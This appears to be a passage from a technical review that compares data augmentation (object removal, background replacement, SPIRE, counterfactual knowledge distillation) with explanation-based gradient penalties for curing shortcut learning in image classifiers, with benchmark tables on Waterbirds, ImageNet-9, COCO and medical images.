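
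The reliance scores mostly agree with the accuracies. With patches, the ordinary ResNet did better on the patch alone than on the item alone at every strength of correlation. Foreground-only training shifted this balance towards the item more consistently than any other single objective. But the test images that show only the item have the same plain background as the images used in that training, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Accuracy under shift doesn't have this problem because it is measured on complete images.

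Faithfulness followed no clear pattern. With strongly correlated backgrounds, foreground-only training improved accuracy and reliance but lowered the faithfulness of all six saliency methods. With strongly correlated patches, the combined objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the item more than it shifted the network's behaviour. A map of the ordinary network can score well on faithfulness because it highlights the patch that the network uses.

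The data are synthetic, and every penalty acted on the plain input gradient. The main results use the penalty weight with the highest accuracy on the shifted test images, although an appendix describes tuning on validation images. Choosing the best of five weights on the test set tends to exaggerate gains, but it does so for both families, so it probably affects the size of the gains more than the ranking.

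Neither augmentation nor the explanation penalty was tested in its strongest form. Foreground-only images remove the shortcut instead of randomising it, and the network still trained on the original images, where the shortcut predicts the label. Randomising the patch's colour would have broken the link more directly. The penalty outside the item was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, and its weight never exceeded 1. Ross and colleagues recommend making the penalty and the loss about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that small weights already changed the saliency maps and that larger ones added little, but larger weights might still have changed the predictions.

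### Removing the object or replacing the background

Chang and colleagues had compared augmentation with explanation penalties five years earlier, on photographs with boxes or outlines marking the objects. They made two kinds of edited image. One keeps the object and replaces the background with noise, shuffled pixels or part of another picture. The other removes the object and fills the hole, for example with an inpainting network.

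An image with the object removed no longer deserves its label y, so its loss is

−log(1 − p(y))

where p(y) is the network's probability for y. With two classes, this is the ordinary log loss with the label flipped. Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water. The originals then pair water with "waterbird", and the edited copies pair the same water with "landbird", so water no longer predicts the label. It is the same cancellation that Joshi and He derived for edited text.

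Chang and colleagues also tried asking for equal probabilities on these images, but this worked poorly, possibly because the spurious feature still predicts the label. In the water example, the originals have a target of 100% waterbird and the copies 50%, so the average target for images with water is still 75% waterbird. This may also partly explain why covering the item did so little in the 2026 benchmark, which used the equal-probability version.

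The comparison method penalized the gradient of the correct class's logit at pixels outside the object. The table shows results on three datasets. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and its hardest test set gives every object a background from the next class. The Waterbirds test swaps the backgrounds. The wildlife camera test uses images from locations not in the training data, and its results are given as AUC.

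| Training | ImageNet-9 | Waterbirds | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.5% | 76.1% | 70.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 48.5% | 77.6% | 72.2 |
| Object removed | 50.0% | 85.6% | 70.4 |
| Background replaced | 53.3% | 80.7% | 70.8 |
| Both edits | 54.2% | 89.6% | 72.3 |
| Both edits and penalty | 55.5% | 90.6% | 73.2 |

The edits clearly outperformed the penalty on the first two datasets. On the wildlife cameras, the penalty alone beat each kind of edit used on its own, but it led the best one, a worst-case change to the background, by only 0.3 points. Adding the penalty to both edits gained about one point on each dataset, which is within the variation between runs on ImageNet-9. The best result for the cameras, 74.0, came from combining the penalty with only the object-removal edit.

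The results depended heavily on how the program filled the hole. On Waterbirds, removing the bird gave 85.6% with inpainting, but only 73.2% with random noise and 71.7% with shuffled pixels, both below ordinary training. A network can learn that a noisy rectangle means "no bird here", and the edited images then teach it nothing about water in normal photographs.

Replacing the background seems to have helped partly by making the network better at recognising objects. On ImageNet-9, shuffling the background pixels raised accuracy even on unaltered photographs, from 82.0% to 83.5%. To measure the background's influence more directly, Chang and colleagues recorded how much swapping in a background from the next class raised the predicted probability of that class. The increase was 10.1 points after ordinary training, 9.9 with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with objects removed.

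Their results also include an early case of a model whose saliency maps were good but whose predictions were poor. With a weight of 1,000, the penalty produced the maps that best matched the birds, scoring 57.7 on the swapped Waterbirds images, compared with 48.8 for ordinary training. But accuracy on those images was 72.4%, lower than without the penalty. Removing the birds and inpainting gave a map score of 48.4, slightly worse than ordinary training, and an accuracy of 85.6%.

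### Making the shortcut independent of the label

Edits that seem sensible for each image can still leave a spurious correlation in the training set as a whole. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) therefore choose edits by counting images. Their method, SPIRE, addresses cases where a network uses one object as a shortcut for detecting another. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, most tennis rackets appear with people. A standard network detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in those without. Hiding the people changed its prediction 63% of the time.

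Suppose a training set has 200 photographs, half with a racket, and 90% of the 200 contain either both a person and a racket or neither. SPIRE takes the 90 photographs with both objects and makes 40 copies without the person and 40 without the racket. From the 90 with neither, it makes 40 copies with a racket added and 40 with a person added. The table compares the result with that of an earlier method, which removes one of the two objects at random from every photograph that contains either.

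| Photograph contains | Original | Random removal | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

After random removal, 62% of photographs with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of photographs without one, so the person still helps predict the racket. With SPIRE, both figures are 50%. SPIRE covers removed objects with a grey box, and half of the photographs with a box contain a racket, so the box doesn't predict the label either. When the two objects rarely appear together, this balance fails because SPIRE has to paste objects only into images that end up with the label and remove them only from images that end up without it. Signs of editing then predict the label.

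Plumb and colleagues tested SPIRE on eight pairs of objects, with 2,000 training images for each and correlations from strongly negative to strongly positive. The five rivals were:

- the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues;
- CDEP, the penalty of Rieger and colleagues;
- random removal;
- gradient supervision, which combines edited images with a penalty;
- feature splitting, which reserves half of the network's features for objects outside their usual context.

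On test sets where the two objects were independent, SPIRE was the most accurate method whenever the correlation was strong in either direction. Most other methods helped when the objects nearly always appeared together. When one object's presence meant the other was probably absent, feature splitting was the only other method that helped, and it helped only slightly. Plumb and colleagues suggest that penalties may interfere with learning, or that their effects may be too local, as in the tanh example. However, they tuned every method on a single pair of objects at a single correlation strength, which disadvantages penalties whose best weight varies between tasks.

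The later experiments compare SPIRE only with feature splitting, the best of the other methods on average. On the full COCO dataset, SPIRE identified 29 pairs of objects in which hiding one changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a network ranks the right images above the rest.

| Test | Ordinary | Feature splitting | SPIRE |
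|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, usual mixture | 64.1 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| COCO, objects independent | 46.2 | 44.7 | 47.3 |
| Unusual scenes, no further training | 38.9 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Runways and streets, aeroplanes independent | 48.9 | 47.8 | 83.2 |

The gains on COCO are modest, perhaps because balancing the data helps only when the spurious object predicts the label in that data. In some of the 29 pairs, such as toothbrushes and people, the objects were already almost uncorrelated. The gain is far larger for runways, where aeroplanes were a strong shortcut. SPIRE could not turn a runway into a street by editing a few objects, so it removed every aeroplane and added one to every image that had none.

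### Explanations as training examples

SPIRE needs to know which object to edit. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the edit from an explanation of the network's own prediction. Its method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, combines the two families by turning explanations into training data. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) had already noted that training on counterexamples has the advantage of working with any explanation method, whereas other approaches depend on a particular one.

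The explanation here is a *counterfactual image*, a realistic and slightly altered version of a photograph that receives a different prediction. The procedure is:

1. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, alters each training image until the network's prediction changes.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
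4. The network trains again on the enlarged set, and the process can repeat.

For example, a network that associates blond hair with women may stop predicting "blond" when the generator turns a blond woman into a blond man. The teacher still classifies the hair as blond, so the method adds the image to the training set with that label. This provides an example of a blond man, the group missing from the original data. In the paper's text, the method also adds images whose core feature did change, with the new label, but the pseudocode leaves them out and later papers discard them.

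The teacher's role is to prevent false accepts. It can be a person, a program that checks whether the changes fall inside a mask, or another network. On a simple synthetic task, all three kinds of teacher improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its performance to chance.

Bender and colleagues compared the method with six others on five datasets. For four of the datasets, they used 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label, which means that shortcut and label match in 98% of images when the two classes are equal in size. The fifth contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size usually indicates their stage of growth but does not define it. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups formed by combining label and shortcut. "Untargeted edits" are made with the same kind of diffusion model but without using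 the classifier. Last-layer retraining balances the groups, and the direction penalty, RR-ClArC, limits the network's sensitivity to one direction in its internal features, as in the experiments of Fel and colleagues.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary | Untargeted edits | Last-layer retraining | Direction penalty | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 54.9% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
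| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour | Hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation ranked first on four of the five datasets and second on the tumour dataset. Untargeted edits had no effect on three of the five, so most of the benefit comes from targeting the classifier's mistakes. The method also worked on the two datasets where Bender and colleagues tested a perfect correlation between the spurious feature and the label, which leaves some groups with no examples to reweight.

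They argue that the comparison disadvantaged their method because the competing methods were given perfect labels for the shortcut. But in most experiments, their method used a teacher network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. The competing methods lacked this information, and few developers would have such a teacher.

The method used to generate counterfactual images also matters. With three older methods, accuracy on the tumour task either stayed at 55.3% or fell, in the worst case to 48.4%.

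*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) sped up production of the images by replacing the step-by-step search with a single change to an image's internal representation, which a diffusion model then turns back into a picture. On the synthetic squares, this raised the rate from about 0.02 to 48 images per second. Each change follows a direction with a fixed meaning, such as hair colour, so the teacher can judge a whole direction at once instead of every image.

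On the squares, the faster method closed 77% of the gap between the original accuracy and 100%, and the slower method closed 91%. On blond hair, the faster method closed 35.5% of the gap and the slower one 23.4%. Judging whole directions worked as well as judging single images on the squares, but on blond hair it reduced the share of the gap closed from 32.7% to 20.9% in the run tested.

Bender and colleagues also tried deleting the shortcut's direction from the representation instead of training on new images. For a simple classifier on top of a large pretrained network, deletion closed 53.4% of the gap on the squares, while training on the new images closed 84.7%. They explain that such networks store the same concept in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others, while editing an image changes them all. A penalty on a single direction could also miss the others.

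### The comparisons side by side

The next table shows how far the best augmentation led the best explanation penalty in each comparison, excluding methods that combine the two. Counterfactual distillation counts as augmentation here because the network trains on edited images. Margins are in points of each study's own measure, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Task | Shortcut | Winner | Margin |
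|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Clothing | All three types | Augmentation | Average gains of up to 4.8, against 1.6 |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Clothing | Colour cast only | Neither | Small, irregular gains |
| Chang and colleagues | Nine types of object | Background | Augmentation | 5.7 |
| Chang and colleagues | Waterbirds | Background | Augmentation | 12.0 |
| Chang and colleagues | Wildlife cameras | Background | Neither | 0.1 |
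| Plumb and colleagues | Everyday objects | Another object | Augmentation | Plotted without figures |
| Bender and colleagues | Square | Background brightness | Augmentation | 15.9 |
| Bender and colleagues | Smiling | Copyright tag | Augmentation | 10.9 |
| Bender and colleagues | Blond hair | Gender | Augmentation | 4.6 |
| Bender and colleagues | Tumour | Hospital | Penalty | 2.6 |
| Bender and colleagues | Follicle stage | Follicle size | Augmentation | 4.1 |

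A penalty won only where the shortcut came from differences in staining and scanning between hospitals, which affect the whole slide much as a colour cast does. This penalty acts on a direction inside the network, so it could be applied without locating the shortcut in the image. Targeted augmentation can also handle this kind of shortcut if someone knows what to vary. Gao and colleagues got their largest gain on tumour slides by randomising the stain colour, which this comparison did not test.

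None of these studies tested the penalties that control the network's behaviour throughout a neighbourhood of each training image, or the combination of a gradient penalty with worst-case changes that did best in Heo and colleagues' experiments. The losses in the table are therefore evidence mainly against penalties on the gradient at the training images themselves.
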